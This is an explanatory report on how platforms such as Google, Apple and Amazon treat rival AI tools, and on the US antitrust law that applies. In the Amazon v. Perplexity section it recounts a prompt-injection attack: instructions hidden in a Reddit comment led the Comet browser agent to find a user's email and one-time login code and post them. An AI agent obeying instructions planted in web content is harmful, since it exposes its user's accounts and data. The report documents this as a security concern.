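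The rule leaves plenty of room for favouritism. Reviewers assess a whole channel but cannot watch every video, so they may look at its main theme, its newest uploads or its most popular ones. They also have to judge whether the creator has added something original, and two reviewers could honestly disagree about the same channel.

The rules leave room for favouritism, but there is no public evidence that YouTube treats videos made with Veo more leniently. To find out, an investigator would have to compare how often channels that post similar material made with different tools lose their pay. Comparing the overall rates for each tool would not be enough, because spammers may prefer whichever tool is cheapest.

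### Who may train AI on YouTube videos

On 9 December 2025 the European Commission opened a formal investigation into how Google uses other people's content for AI. Half of it concerns YouTube. According to *Commission opens investigation into possible anticompetitive conduct by Google*, anyone who uploads a video must let Google use it for several purposes, including training generative AI. Google doesn't pay creators for this, and YouTube's policies bar rival AI developers from training on the same videos.

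As an exception to the bar on rivals, creators have been able since December 2024 to let outside companies train on their videos, choosing either all companies or specific ones from a list. The list started with 18 companies, according to Tubefilter's *YouTube will let creators consent to AI training* (2024), and The Decoder's *YouTube's new controls let creators decide if AI can train* includes OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft among them. A rival can therefore obtain some YouTube videos lawfully.

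The exception still gives rivals less access than Google, which starts with permission to use every upload. The setting is off unless a creator turns it on, and everyone else with rights in the video must also agree. YouTube says in *Your content & third-party training* that it is not arranging payments between AI developers and creators, so most creators have little reason to look for the setting.

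YouTube presents the setting as a way for creators to keep control of their work. This is a good reason to require their permission before OpenAI trains on their videos, and an equally good reason to require it before Google does. Google could argue that YouTube gives creators free hosting and an audience, while an outside developer gives them nothing. That might justify some difference in terms, but it is a less convincing reason to deny creators any choice about whether Google trains on their videos.

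The complaint has two parts, and they call for different solutions. If the problem is that Google takes creators' work on unfair terms, it could pay them or let them refuse, but that would not give rivals any more videos. If the problem is that rivals lack the videos, Google could open YouTube to them on the terms it gives itself, but creators would then have even less control. Helping both groups would probably require payment.

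The terms clearly differ, but the effect of that difference on competition is still uncertain. The Commission says only that Google "may have used" the videos in this way. It would also need to show that YouTube's videos give Google an advantage that rivals can't match with material from elsewhere. Several companies have built good video generators without YouTube's permission, which suggests that rivals can match it, but this evidence is weakened by the possibility that some of them used YouTube videos anyway.

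Google replied that the complaint "risks stifling innovation in a market that is more competitive than ever" (quoted in Chan, 2025, *Google illegally scraped the web to fix its AI problems*). It added that it would keep working with the news and creative industries. Competition among AI models is intense, but the Commission's concern is whether Google uses its position in search and video to gain an edge.

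### Publishers and Google's AI answers

The other half of the investigation concerns news sites and other web publishers. Google's AI Overviews are AI-generated summaries that appear above the ordinary search results, and its AI Mode answers questions like a chatbot. Both draw on publishers' articles. The Commission is concerned that Google used the articles without appropriate payment, and that publishers could not refuse without losing their place in Google Search, which many depend on for readers.

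The dispute is partly about paying publishers, but it also affects rival AI companies. A publisher that blocks OpenAI's software from reading its site loses relatively few visitors, so OpenAI may have to pay for the articles or do without them. If the same publisher blocked Google, it could lose a large part of its readership. Google's search business may therefore have given its AI free access to material that competitors had to buy.

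Google has since changed its terms. On 3 June 2026 the UK's competition authority ordered it to let publishers keep their content out of its AI features, and the same day Google announced an opt-out that it plans to extend worldwide. Google says opting out will not affect a site's ranking in ordinary results. In July the Commission sent publishers a questionnaire asking whether they would use the opt-out and why, with replies due by 28 August. *EU antitrust regulators quiz publishers on Google's AI search opt-out* (2026), a Reuters report in The Express Tribune, says the answers could determine the outcome of the case.

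Many publishers may decide not to use Google's AI opt-out because, as Stanciuc (2026) points out in *Brussels is asking publishers whether Google’s AI opt-out is any use*, a publisher that leaves may disappear from the part of the page people see first. Suppose ten newspapers cover the same election result and one opts out. Google can still write its summary from the other nine, so the tenth loses its link in the summary and gains few extra visits. If all ten opted out, Google would have much less to summarise and people would have more reason to click, but no newspaper can bring that about alone. A low opt-out rate would therefore not show that publishers are content with the terms.

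Five French publisher groups, representing magazines and online news sites among others, announced a complaint to the Commission on 29 October 2026. They object that Google uses their articles for answers likely to replace visits to their sites and gives them no effective control, according to Rijo (2026), *Google faces EU complaint from five French publisher groups over AI Overviews*. Their public statement contains no traffic figures. A French press association had already asked the national competition authority to make Google pay, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *French media ask the competition watchdog to make Google pay*. That authority may have limited room to act, because once the Commission investigates a practice, national authorities can no longer apply EU competition rules to it.

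Turkey, outside the EU, has moved faster. On 8 October 2026 its Competition Board ordered Google to let news publishers decide whether its AI features may use their content, without any effect on their visibility elsewhere on Google. The order also requires Google not to discriminate among publishers and to reflect the economic value of their content. The authority announced the order on 2 November, together with a full investigation. *Turkey forces Google to let news sites exit AI Overviews* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the announcement contains no deadline or technical method. The Board had also asked in its preliminary inquiry whether the AI features shut out rival chatbots, so the case may come to deal with self-preferencing more directly than the dispute over publishers' terms suggests.

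A similar argument has failed in the United States. Penske, which publishes *Rolling Stone* and *Variety*, argued that Google in effect forced publishers to supply content for its AI answers in return for search traffic. Judge Amit Mehta dismissed the claim because the publishers had not shown any actual agreement to exchange one for the other, writing that "an expectation is not an agreement" (quoted in Schwartz, 2026, *Google AI Overview Lawsuit Dismissed*). Mehta expressed sympathy for the publishers and said the court did not treat their alleged harm lightly. The ruling was based on what this legal theory requires, so it doesn't settle whether Google's terms harm competition.

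By early December 2026, a year after opening its investigation, the Commission had announced neither formal charges nor a decision. It has no legal deadline and could fine Google up to 10% of its worldwide annual revenue. In July 2026, the Commission fined Google €460 million in a separate DMA decision over its treatment of nine of its own services in search results. That decision made no finding about AI Overviews (Rijo, 2026, *Google faces cease-and-desist orders on nine services in EU search decision*).

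## How have app stores and shopping sites applied security rules to rival AI tools?

Security rules can keep an AI tool off people's phones or out of their accounts, while content rules limit what people can publish with it. Apple has blocked AI coding apps on the iPhone, citing a rule about unreviewed code. Two of Elon Musk's companies have accused Apple of favouring ChatGPT in its App Store, and Amazon has sued the AI company Perplexity to keep Perplexity's shopping agent out of Amazon customers' accounts. Only Musk's companies relied on competition law, and they settled with Apple before any court decided whether they were right.

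### Why Apple restricts code it has not reviewed

Apple reviews every app before it appears in the App Store, but an app could evade this review if it were able to download new code afterwards. A torch app, for example, could pass the review and then start copying its users' contacts. Guideline 2.5.2 in Apple's *App Review Guidelines* therefore prohibits apps from downloading, installing or running code that "introduces or changes features or functionality of the app". Apple makes a limited exception for apps that teach programming, provided users can see and edit all the code.

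Some developers try to deceive app reviewers. In October 2026 Apple added Guideline 2.5.19, which restates its ban on apps that behave differently after review. Rijo (2026) reports in *Apple's App Store rules now require apps to remove AI intimate imagery* that Apple's example was an app that reveals a "nudification" feature, which makes fake sexual images of real people, only after approval.

An AI coding app conflicts with Apple's Guideline 2.5.2 even if its developer is honest. In these apps, a person describes a program in ordinary language and an AI model writes it, a practice called "vibe coding". If someone asks for a calculator that splits a restaurant bill, the app sends the request to a model on its developer's servers, the model writes the code, and the app loads the result into a preview window for the user to try. Apple's reviewers never saw the calculator that is now running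 on the phone, because it didn't exist when they approved the app.

How much risk this adds depends on how the app shows the preview. Replit, a popular coding app, uses an embedded web view, a small browser window inside the app. Code there runs under much the same restrictions as an ordinary website, and the iPhone's Safari browser already runs unreviewed code from websites. But the surrounding app can give a page in its web view extra abilities, such as access to photos that the user has shared with the app. A dishonest developer could use these abilities to add features that Apple would have refused. Apple therefore has a reason to care where the preview runs, though a weaker one than if the code ran outside a web view.

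### What Apple asked the coding apps to change

In March 2026 the news site The Information reported that Apple was refusing to publish updates to the vibe-coding apps Replit and Vibecode unless their makers changed the apps. MacRumors' *Apple Quietly Blocks Updates for Popular 'Vibe Coding' Apps* summarises the report and includes Apple's reply. Replit expected Apple to approve its update if it opened generated apps in an external browser instead of its own web view. Apple's reviewers told Vibecode that they would probably approve its update if it stopped generating software for Apple devices.

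Apple's request to Replit fits the security reason fairly well. The user can still try the calculator, but Replit can no longer give it access to any of the Replit app's own abilities. The user has to leave the app for each preview, which is somewhat inconvenient.

Apple went much further with Vibecode, asking it to remove the feature for writing iPhone apps. These apps can use more of the phone's functions than a web page can, so Apple had more reason to worry about previews of them, but it could have objected to the previews alone. Anyone who wrote an iPhone app with Vibecode would still have to submit it to Apple's reviewers before others could download it from the App Store. Removing the feature adds little protection for users beyond that review, and it removes much of the reason to use Vibecode.

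A third app, Anything, tried the change that Apple reportedly wanted from Replit, but Apple rejected it. According to *Updates to Vibe Coding Apps Rejected From the App Store*, a blog post that collects reports and developers' comments on the dispute, Anything arrived on the iPhone in November 2025. Its co-founder, Dhruv Amin, says people used it to publish thousands of apps in the App Store. Apple began blocking its updates in December. Amin then submitted a version that showed previews in a web browser, but Apple rejected it and removed the whole app on 26 March 2026, citing Guideline 2.5.2.

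Apple may have found another problem with Anything. If it didn't, its reviewers applied the same guideline differently to two competing apps within a few weeks. Either way, a developer who copied Replit's solution could not count on approval.

Replit, which last updated its app in January, fell from first to third among free developer tools in Apple's chart. The company blamed the fall partly on the blocked updates, according to a source quoted in the report. This is plausible, because an AI product that goes two months without improvements falls behind quickly. But a two-place drop is weak evidence of foreclosure, because a rival's successful launch could have the same effect and the chart doesn't show how many users Replit lost, if any.

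The coding tools also remain available as websites, which Apple does not review. In its guidelines, Apple recommends "the open Internet" to developers who don't like its rules. The web is a better alternative for coding tools than for most apps, since many people prefer to program at a computer anyway. Developers cannot avoid Guideline 2.5.2 by moving to a rival app store in the European Union or Japan, because Apple also applies it to iPhone apps distributed outside its own store there.

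### Is Apple's rule old and general?

Apple replied that it has no rule specifically against vibe coding and was applying a long-standing ban. It also said it had stayed in regular contact with the developer about the violations.

The rule is old. Programmers were already arguing in 2012 about which code-running apps Apple would allow, as the online discussion *appstore ios apps and interpreted code where do they draw the line* shows. The blog post on the coding apps also links to earlier reports on the same blog of trouble over Pythonista, an app for writing Python programs, and iDOS, which runs old PC software. Neither app competed with an Apple AI product. Given this history, Apple probably did not invent its objection to get rid of Replit.

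Apple has narrowed its exceptions for apps that download code. In 2017 it allowed apps for teaching, developing or testing code to do so in limited circumstances. The current exception covers only educational apps. Replit could have made a good case under the older wording, but it is hard to call the app educational when someone uses it to build a booking system for a hair salon. Apple narrowed the wording before AI coding apps became popular, so it probably wasn't thinking of them. It could restore the older exception fairly easily.

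Apple's enforcement is harder to defend than the rule's wording. The blog post questions why Apple blocked the updates if the apps had broken a long-standing rule from the start. The app Anything had passed review in November without difficulty. According to one account of The Information's report, Apple did not impose the same limits on v0, a coding app from the software company Vercel. The design app Canva, which can generate quizzes and other small interactive items, could raise the same problem. Technical differences between these apps may explain Apple's decisions, but Apple has not published an explanation that would let developers check.

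Apple also has two commercial reasons to prefer a strict reading of its rules. First, Apple earns no commission on programs that run on the web, so tools that make such programs easy to build threaten some App Store revenue. Second, the coding apps compete with Xcode, Apple's program for writing iPhone software. In February 2026, weeks before the reports about Replit, Apple released a version of Xcode in which AI agents from Anthropic and OpenAI can write code, test it and correct their own mistakes.

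The timing is weaker evidence against Apple than it seems, because Apple had begun blocking Anything's updates in December, two months before the new Xcode came out. Apple knew its own plans in December, though, so this doesn't rule out a connection. Xcode is also free and runs only on Mac computers, while the blocked apps let people program on a phone. Apple gains when someone moves from Replit to Xcode mainly because that person is then more likely to make software for Apple's devices.

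Another possible reason for strictness is the number of apps that people now make with AI, since reviewers with so many to check may well miss dangerous ones. *Vibecoded apps are flooding Apple's App Store* (Mehrotra, 2026) reports that submissions to the App Store doubled in 2026 but downloads did not keep pace. At its developers' conference in June, Apple said that it was receiving more than 1,000 submissions an hour, which *Apple needs a better solution for the App Store's vibe coding flood* (Burkhardt, 2026) discusses as a problem for the store.

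This is a good reason to restrict the apps that people submit, as Apple did on 9 June when it changed its guidelines to target apps that "do not add value to the App Store" (Mendes, 2026, *Apple tightens App Store rules against apps that ‘do not add value’*). But it is a poor reason to restrict the tools, because the agents in Xcode also help people produce apps faster, and reviewers have the same work to do whichever tool a developer used.

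Apple changed the guidelines again on 16 October 2026. Its announcement covered intimate images, apps that change after approval, and apps that facilitate trafficking or child exploitation. It did not mention Guideline 2.5.2 or an exception for AI coding tools. The new Guideline 2.5.19 shows what a narrower approach could look like, since it punishes developers for deceiving reviewers, and Replit is open about generating software. But Apple can enforce a ban on deception only after it catches a developer, while Guideline 2.5.2 lets it reject a risky design before the app reaches users.

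### Musk's companies against Apple and OpenAI

On 25 August 2025, X Corp., which owns the social network X, and xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, sued Apple and OpenAI in a federal court in Texas. They alleged that Apple and OpenAI had conspired to monopolise the markets for smartphones and AI chatbots, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Elon Musk's X Corp, SpaceXAI resolve Antitrust Lawsuit Against Apple* (2026).

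Musk's companies complained mainly about Apple's agreement to build ChatGPT into the iPhone. Since December 2024, Apple's assistant, Siri, has been able to pass a question to ChatGPT if the user agrees. No other chatbot was integrated with Siri in this way when the companies sued. They argued that the arrangement gave OpenAI a huge supply of users' questions, which it could use to improve ChatGPT and which rivals could not get elsewhere.

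They also accused Apple of manipulating the App Store by ranking Grok lower than it deserved, leaving it out of recommended lists that included ChatGPT, and taking too long to review its updates. The claim about slow reviews is hard to test because only Apple has the records that would show why one update took longer than another. If one chatbot's update takes two days and another's takes nine, the reviewers may have found a safety problem in the second, or they may have put off reviewing it.

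ChatGPT belongs to OpenAI, not Apple, so this was not self-preferencing in the usual sense. Apple can take a commission on Grok subscriptions sold through the App Store, just as it can on ChatGPT subscriptions, so it doesn't obviously gain from steering users towards OpenAI. Musk's companies argued that Apple's motive was fear of "super apps", which combine messaging, payments and other services, because people who do everything in one app can more easily switch to another brand of phone. Such defensive leveraging is possible in theory, but X was still far from being a super app.

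The public evidence on rankings favours Apple. The Chinese chatbot DeepSeek reached first place in the US App Store in January 2025, followed by Google's Gemini that September and Anthropic's Claude in early 2026. These cases disprove Musk's claim, made after DeepSeek's success and shortly before the lawsuit, that Apple made it impossible for any AI company except its partner OpenAI to reach first place. They do not rule out a smaller bias, because Apple could push an app down a few places or omit it from a recommended list without stopping a very popular rival from reaching the top.

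Grok's safety record further complicates the accusation. In January 2026, three US senators urged Apple and Google to remove X and Grok from their stores after Grok had produced sexualised images of real people without their consent. Apple kept both apps, even though the images gave it a strong pretext to exclude Grok.

Apple asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that its agreement with OpenAI was not exclusive and that competition law did not oblige it to work with every chatbot regardless of quality, privacy or safety. The safety argument is somewhat persuasive for a function built into Siri, because users may reasonably hold Apple responsible for the answers. It is less persuasive for App Store rankings, since Apple had already accepted Grok into the store. Judge Mark Pittman refused to dismiss the case in autumn 2025 and left the merits to be decided later.

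In January 2026, Apple agreed to use Google's Gemini as the basis for its own AI models. The agreement did not help Grok, but it weakened the claim that Apple had tied itself to OpenAI.

Musk's companies dropped their claims against Apple on 14 September 2026 (Katz, 2026, *Elon Musk's X, SpaceXAI Resolve Apple Antitrust Claims*). By then xAI had become SpaceXAI, a part of Musk's rocket company. The two sides disclosed no terms, and the case against OpenAI continued. OpenAI asked to see the settlement, arguing that it might undermine the remaining claims. Pittman read the settlement in private and refused the request because the settlement was not relevant to the case against OpenAI, according to Law360's *OpenAI Can't See SpaceXAI, Apple Antitrust Settlement Terms*.

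The settlement leaves the accusations about rankings and review delays unproven. Musk's companies may have settled because they thought they would lose, or because Apple offered them something valuable, such as a better position on the iPhone. The remaining case may produce evidence about the ChatGPT agreement, but it is unlikely to reveal much about how Apple reviews competing chatbots, because OpenAI doesn't run the App Store.

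### Amazon against Perplexity

Perplexity makes Comet, a web browser with an optional AI assistant that can shop for its user, for example by finding the cheapest suitable printer cartridge on Amazon. According to *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (Rijo, 2026), the assistant takes screenshots of the Amazon page and sends them from the user's computer to Perplexity's servers, which reply with instructions on where to go. The assistant then follows those instructions in the browser, where the user has already logged in to Amazon.

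Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025, alleging that Perplexity's Comet browser entered customers' accounts without Amazon's permission and disguised itself as an ordinary Chrome browser. Amazon also said Perplexity ignored repeated requests to stop and released a new version to get around a technical block. It argued that agents which shop for people should operate openly and respect a shop's decision about whether to deal with them. It compared them to food delivery apps, which it said need a restaurant's agreement.

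Amazon's security concern is serious. An AI assistant can mistake text on a web page for instructions from its user. Someone could hide a sentence in a product description telling the assistant to buy ten of the item or send them to a different address. In August 2025, researchers at Brave, which makes a competing browser, demonstrated a similar attack on Comet. They hid instructions in a Reddit comment and asked Comet to summarise the page. Comet followed the instructions, found the user's email address and a one-time login code, and posted both for the attacker to read. Brave has an interest in making Comet look bad, but it published the steps of the attack, which makes the result more convincing than a warning alone.

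The screenshots add a privacy risk because a logged-in Amazon page can show a customer's name, address and past orders. The customer has agreed to let Perplexity help, but may not realise how much it can see. If something goes wrong, that customer will probably complain to Amazon first.

Perplexity replied that Comet acts for the user and should have the same rights on a website as the user. It accused Amazon of wanting to keep showing advertisements. Amazon earned more than $50 billion from advertising in 2024, much of it from sellers who paid for a better position in search results. An assistant that compares every product on price and ratings need not favor those at the top. If many people shopped this way, sellers would have less reason to pay for position.

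Amazon also has its own shopping assistant, Rufus, which answers questions about products. In November 2025, the month it sued Perplexity, Amazon announced that Rufus could buy an item automatically once the price fell to a level the customer had chosen. Amazon therefore competes directly with Comet, whose success could cost Amazon much more than Rufus's earnings.

Amazon and Perplexity's disagreement about disguised AI agents is central to the case. Amazon wants agents to identify themselves, which would be a reasonable safety requirement. It could then watch for unusual purchases, ask customers to confirm large orders, or suspend a faulty agent without affecting others. But once Perplexity's Comet identifies itself, Amazon can also block it. Perplexity would be more willing to accept the requirement if Amazon promised to admit any agent that met published safety standards.

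In March 2026 a district court in California granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that applies while a case continues. Judge Maxine Chesney found that Comet probably accessed customers' accounts with their permission but without Amazon's, and that Amazon was likely to win under computer hacking laws.

The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, cancelled the injunction on 4 August. Under the federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, Amazon had to show that Perplexity intentionally accessed its computers without authorisation, obtained information and caused at least $5,000 of loss in a year. Amazon had shown enough loss, but the judges held that the assistant is a tool and that the person using it, rather than Perplexity, accesses Amazon. Perplexity's servers receive screenshots and send back instructions without connecting to Amazon's. Amazon's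 claim under a similar Californian law failed for the same reason.

Amazon had relied on an earlier case that Facebook won against Power Ventures, which brought people's social media accounts together in one place and kept doing so after Facebook objected. The judges did not think this case decided the dispute. They also declined to decide whether Comet is more like a browser that fills in a delivery address, as Perplexity argued, or a human shopper, as Amazon argued.

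The court added that the injunction "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology", as quoted in MediaPost's *Appeals Court Sides Against Amazon, Lifts Perplexity Ban* (2026). The court did not find that Comet was safe or that Amazon had broken competition law, though its reasoning here sounds like competition law.

Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider, calling Comet "uniquely reckless", according to Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*. The court left its ruling in place on 10 September, MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reported. The case has gone back to the district court, and Amazon no longer has an injunction there.

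The ruling does not give AI agents a right to shop anywhere. Amazon can still set conditions in its terms of service, and the court did not order it to make its site work with Comet. The result also depends on Comet running on the customer's own computer. Some other agents run a browser in their maker's data centre, and a court could more easily find that the maker, rather than the customer, is accessing the shop's computers.

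### Did the owners' own tools face the same rules?

| Rule or practice | What it can protect | Treatment of the owner's or partner's tool |
|---|---|---|
| Apple's ban on apps that run unreviewed code | iPhone users, from apps that change after review | Xcode runs on the Mac, outside the iPhone rule |
| Apple's app reviews and rankings | Users, from unsafe or poor apps | ChatGPT's app needs Apple's approval too, but ChatGPT also had a place in Siri that Grok lacked |
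| Amazon's ban on agents without its permission | Customers' accounts and payments | Rufus already works inside Amazon |

Rufus is part of Amazon's site and Meta AI is part of WhatsApp, so a ban on outside agents cannot affect them. A more useful test for self-preferencing is whether the platform's owner accepts the same risk from its own assistant.

Apple does accept some of the risk of unreviewed apps. In its guidelines, it suggests that people who want to make an app for family and friends use Xcode to put it on a device for free. Apple doesn't review apps installed this way. It limits the danger by requiring the user to turn on a developer setting and by making apps installed with a free account stop working after seven days. Apple could offer Replit and Vibecode something similar, such as a preview that expires and cannot access the user's contacts or photos. This might be harder to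 secure on a phone than through a Mac, but the Xcode arrangement shows that Apple sometimes accepts other protections in place of prior review.

Amazon has gone further by sending its own agent to other companies' shops. Its Buy for Me service, in testing since April 2025, lets customers choose a product in Amazon's app and then buys it for them on the brand's own website. In January 2026 several small retailers complained that Amazon had listed their goods for this service without asking them. Amazon replied that they could opt out. It held Perplexity to a stricter standard, expecting it to stay off Amazon's site unless Amazon agreed. Amazon can point out that its agent doesn't enter a customer's existing account at the other shop, so less can go wrong. This might justify stricter security checks on Comet, but it doesn't explain why Perplexity should need Amazon's permission if Amazon doesn't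 need permission from other shops.

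## What does US antitrust law allow?

Amazon relied on computer hacking laws to keep Perplexity's shopping agent out, so the courts never considered whether competition law gave Perplexity a right to access Amazon's site. Perplexity would have had difficulty proving such a right. No US statute generally forbids a company from favouring its own products, even if it has a monopoly. A rival must show that the favouritism is a kind of conduct that courts have condemned under the Sherman Act of 1890.

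Section 2 of the Sherman Act prohibits monopolisation and applies to companies acting alone. A plaintiff has to prove that the company has monopoly power in a defined market, and that it gained or kept this power through anticompetitive conduct rather than a better product, business skill or luck. Section 1 prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and a plaintiff can win under it by proving less market power. The Ninth Circuit appeals court held in *Epic Games, Inc. v. Apple, Inc.* (2023), a case about Apple's App Store, that a platform's standard terms count as an agreement even if nobody can negotiate them. A company that objects to a platform's rule can therefore often sue under both sections.

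Many AI companies would fail to prove monopoly power. In *United States of America v. Apple, Inc* (2025), Judge Xavier Neals of the US District Court for the District of New Jersey noted that courts in that region infer monopoly power from a market share of 60% or more, if new competitors also face significant barriers. Apple argued that the Supreme Court had never found monopoly power at a market share below 75%. The European Commission, by contrast, treats a sustained 50% share as evidence of dominance.

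### Refusing to deal with a rival

US law rarely punishes a company for refusing to deal with its rivals, so a platform owner will usually describe a ban on outside AI tools as a refusal to deal. In *Verizon v. Trinko* (2004), a customer of one of Verizon's rivals sued, claiming that Verizon had served rivals badly on the local telephone network that telecoms law required it to share. The Supreme Court held that this did not violate the Sherman Act. It reasoned that forced sharing discourages companies from building valuable facilities, makes judges set prices and terms, and may help competitors collude.

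The main exception comes from *Aspen Skiing* (1985). A company that owned three of the four ski mountains in Aspen, Colorado, had for years sold a joint ticket with the owner of the fourth. It ended the arrangement and then refused to sell its rival lift tickets even at full retail price. The Supreme Court upheld a jury's verdict against the company because the jury could have concluded that it gave up immediate income to weaken a competitor. In *Trinko*, the court described *Aspen Skiing* as "at or near the outer boundary" of liability.

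To use this exception, an AI company needs a history of voluntary dealing and evidence that the platform owner sacrificed short-term profit. A messaging service that had sold access to outside assistants and then refused to keep selling it would fit these requirements fairly well, but one that had provided access for free would fit badly because it lost no revenue by stopping.

The profit requirement produces odd results. In the invented marketplace described earlier, a ban on outside AI tools counts as a sacrifice only if so many sellers leave that the owner loses money. If the ban is profitable immediately, perhaps because sellers have nowhere else to go, the owner faces less legal risk even though the ban may do more harm.

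Software companies have already brought and lost cases of this kind. In *Novell v. Microsoft* (2013), Microsoft had shared certain Windows functions with Novell, which then made the word processor WordPerfect. Microsoft later withdrew them, which helped its own word processor, Word. The Tenth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled for Microsoft because Novell had not shown that Microsoft gave up short-term profit.

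### Forcing customers to take a second product

Tying is often a better argument. A company ties two products when it sells one only to customers who also take the other, or who agree not to buy the other from anyone else. The second form matters for AI tools because a marketplace could argue that it forces nobody to use its listing assistant, since sellers may write their listings by hand. Apple made a similar argument about its payment system, pointing to thousands of developers who sell nothing inside their apps, and the Ninth Circuit rejected it.

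The plaintiff also has to show that the two products are separate. Courts look at whether customers want to buy them separately and whether other companies sell them that way. Separateness would be easy to prove for a listing tool that hundreds of thousands of sellers already buy elsewhere. It would be harder to prove for an AI summary inside a search engine, since the owner could argue that the summary is part of what a search engine now does.

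Courts condemn some ties without examining their benefits, if the seller has market power and the tie affects a more than trivial amount of trade. The appeals court in *United States v. Microsoft* (2001) made an exception for software platforms, reasoning that combining software functions can bring benefits that judges have little experience of. The Ninth Circuit adopted the exception for app stores. Courts would therefore probably examine the benefits of a tie between a platform and an AI assistant, and the owner could argue that the combination is safer.

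### Designing a product to exclude

*Microsoft* is also the leading case on exclusionary product design. Microsoft feared that developers might write programs for Netscape's web browser instead of for Windows, making it easier for people to leave Windows. It therefore barred computer makers from removing the icon for its own browser, Internet Explorer, or changing how Windows started up. It also built Internet Explorer into Windows in ways that made it hard to remove. Companies that run search engines or make phones could have the same fear about AI assistants today.

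Courts in such cases shift the burden of proof between the plaintiff and the company. The plaintiff must first show that the conduct harms competition, not only one competitor. The company must then offer a procompetitive justification that is not a pretext. If it does, the plaintiff must rebut the justification or prove that the harm outweighs the benefit.

Microsoft's liability for each practice depended on how specific its reasons were. It left Internet Explorer out of the Windows menu for removing programs and mixed the browser's code with the operating system's. It defended these practices only with general claims about the benefits of integration, and the court found both unlawful. Windows also sometimes opened Internet Explorer when the user had chosen another browser as the default. Microsoft gave technical reasons for this, such as a help system that needed functions Netscape lacked.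 The government did not rebut them, so Microsoft was not liable for that practice.

An owner that blocks a rival AI agent should therefore have to say which attack the block prevents. Some courts are more lenient, however. In *Allied Orthopedic v. Tyco* (2010), the Ninth Circuit held that a design change that genuinely improves a product is lawful unless the company also does something else anticompetitive. Ninth Circuit judges do not weigh the size of the improvement against the harm to rivals. This rule would protect an assistant built into a phone much more than it would protect a contract that forbids competing assistants.

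In a more recent case, *CoStar v. CREXi* (2025), the Ninth Circuit ruled for CREXi, the company seeking access to information. CoStar runs property listing sites and also powers the websites of real estate brokers. Its competitor CREXi alleged that CoStar blocked it from reading listings on those brokers' public websites, even when the brokers wanted to share them. The court held that such technical barriers could be anticompetitive, though CREXi still had to prove its allegations. The developer of an AI agent might make the same argument if a platform blocked the agent from reading users' own data when those users wanted it to.

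### Is safety a defence?

Professional groups have tried to defend restrictions on competition by arguing that competition is dangerous. The National Society of Professional Engineers forbade its members to bid against one another on price because it thought low bids would lead to inferior work and unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court rejected this defence in 1978, leaving it to Congress to decide whether an industry is too dangerous for competition.

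The Indiana Federation of Dentists lost in 1986 for a similar reason. Its members had agreed not to send patients' X-rays to insurers, which used them to check whether treatment was necessary. The dentists said patients would suffer because insurers would make bad decisions from X-rays alone. The court thought this amounted to saying that customers would choose badly if they had more information.

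A platform owner would make the same mistake if it argued that people should have only one AI assistant because they can't be trusted to choose between several. But most owners claim only that a particular tool leaks data or posts fake listings and that customers prefer a platform without it. Neither case rules out that argument, and in the engineers' case the Supreme Court listed safety among the things companies compete on.

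### Standards that competitors write

The companies that make AI agents may one day certify one another's products. Two Supreme Court cases suggest how they could use certification to shut out competitors. In *Radiant Burners* (1961), a manufacturer of gas heaters alleged that it had twice failed to get a seal of approval from the American Gas Association, whose members included its competitors, and that gas companies then refused to supply gas for its heater. It also alleged that the tests were not objective and that its heater was safer than some approved ones. The Court allowed the case to proceed.

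*Allied Tube* (1988) shows how a company can capture a reputable standards body. Many US states and cities adopted an electrical safety code written by a private fire protection association. When the association considered approving plastic pipe for electrical wiring, makers of steel pipe recruited about 230 people to join and vote against it. The proposal lost by 394 votes to 390. The steel pipe makers had argued that plastic pipe could give off toxic fumes in a fire, which was a reasonable concern, but they were still liable because they had packed the meeting instead of relying on the technical argument.

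Both cases involved groups of companies. If Apple, Google and Amazon agreed to admit only AI agents that pass a joint security test, an excluded developer could use these precedents directly. They are less useful against a platform owner that writes its own test, because a company acting alone is not conspiring with anyone. The developer could still argue by analogy that a test deserves less trust when the people who set it profit from a rival's failure.

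### Why Apple's security defence succeeded

*Epic v. Apple* is the most important precedent for platform security rules. Epic Games, maker of the video game *Fortnite*, challenged Apple's requirements that iPhone apps come only from the App Store and use Apple's payment system for in-app purchases. Most such cases end when the plaintiff fails to show harm to competition, but Epic did show it. The trial judge found that Apple had 52% to 57% of the market for mobile game transactions and that its App Store profit margins had exceeded 75% for years.

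Apple answered that its rules made the iPhone safer and more private, which attracted customers. Epic objected that these were social benefits unrelated to competition. The Ninth Circuit disagreed, citing surveys in which 50% to 62% of iPhone users said that security and privacy were important to their purchase. Buyers could choose Apple's closed system or pay a little less for apps on Android and accept slightly more risk. This reasoning is persuasive when customers have a real choice of platform, but much weaker when a platform has no close competitor, because customers who dislike its security policy can't switch.

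Epic then had to prove that a less restrictive alternative existed. In the Ninth Circuit, an alternative must be "virtually as effective" as the existing rule and must not cost significantly more. Epic proposed the system Apple uses on Mac computers, where people can install software from anywhere and Apple runs an automatic malware scan on programs that developers submit. Apple replied that on the iPhone its employees also check whether an app does what its developer says it does, and would reject, for example, a noughts-and-crosses game that asked for health data. The court accepted that scanning alone was not as effective.

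In 2021, the trial judge in *Epic v. Apple* found that nobody could automate the human check that compares an app's description with the data it requests. A developer suing today could argue that an AI model can do this. The developer would need to test the model on real malicious apps, since Epic lost partly because its security expert had not considered fraud.

Epic also suggested that Apple keep its human review but let developers distribute approved apps elsewhere. The judges agreed that this would clearly protect users about as well, but rejected it because Epic had not explained how Apple would collect payment for the use of its technology. So a security rule can survive even when the plaintiff has found an equally secure alternative. The maker of a rival AI tool should propose a price for access as well as a safety test.

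Apple's security justification for the payment rule was even weaker. The trial judge found that Apple had not shown how its payment system differed from others, and the appeals court thought this hard to reconcile with her conclusion that opening up payments would harm security. But the appeals court did not have to resolve the conflict, because Epic's alternative again failed on the question of Apple's compensation.

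Where no adequate alternative exists, the Ninth Circuit requires judges to weigh the harms against the benefits, though it expects this to confirm the earlier result in most cases. The American Antitrust Institute, which favours stronger enforcement, criticised the test for alternatives as relatively onerous and pointed out that Apple already used the system Epic had proposed. Epic Games (2023) asked the Supreme Court to settle a disagreement among appeals courts about whether an alternative may impose any extra cost. In January 2024, the Court declined to hear the case.

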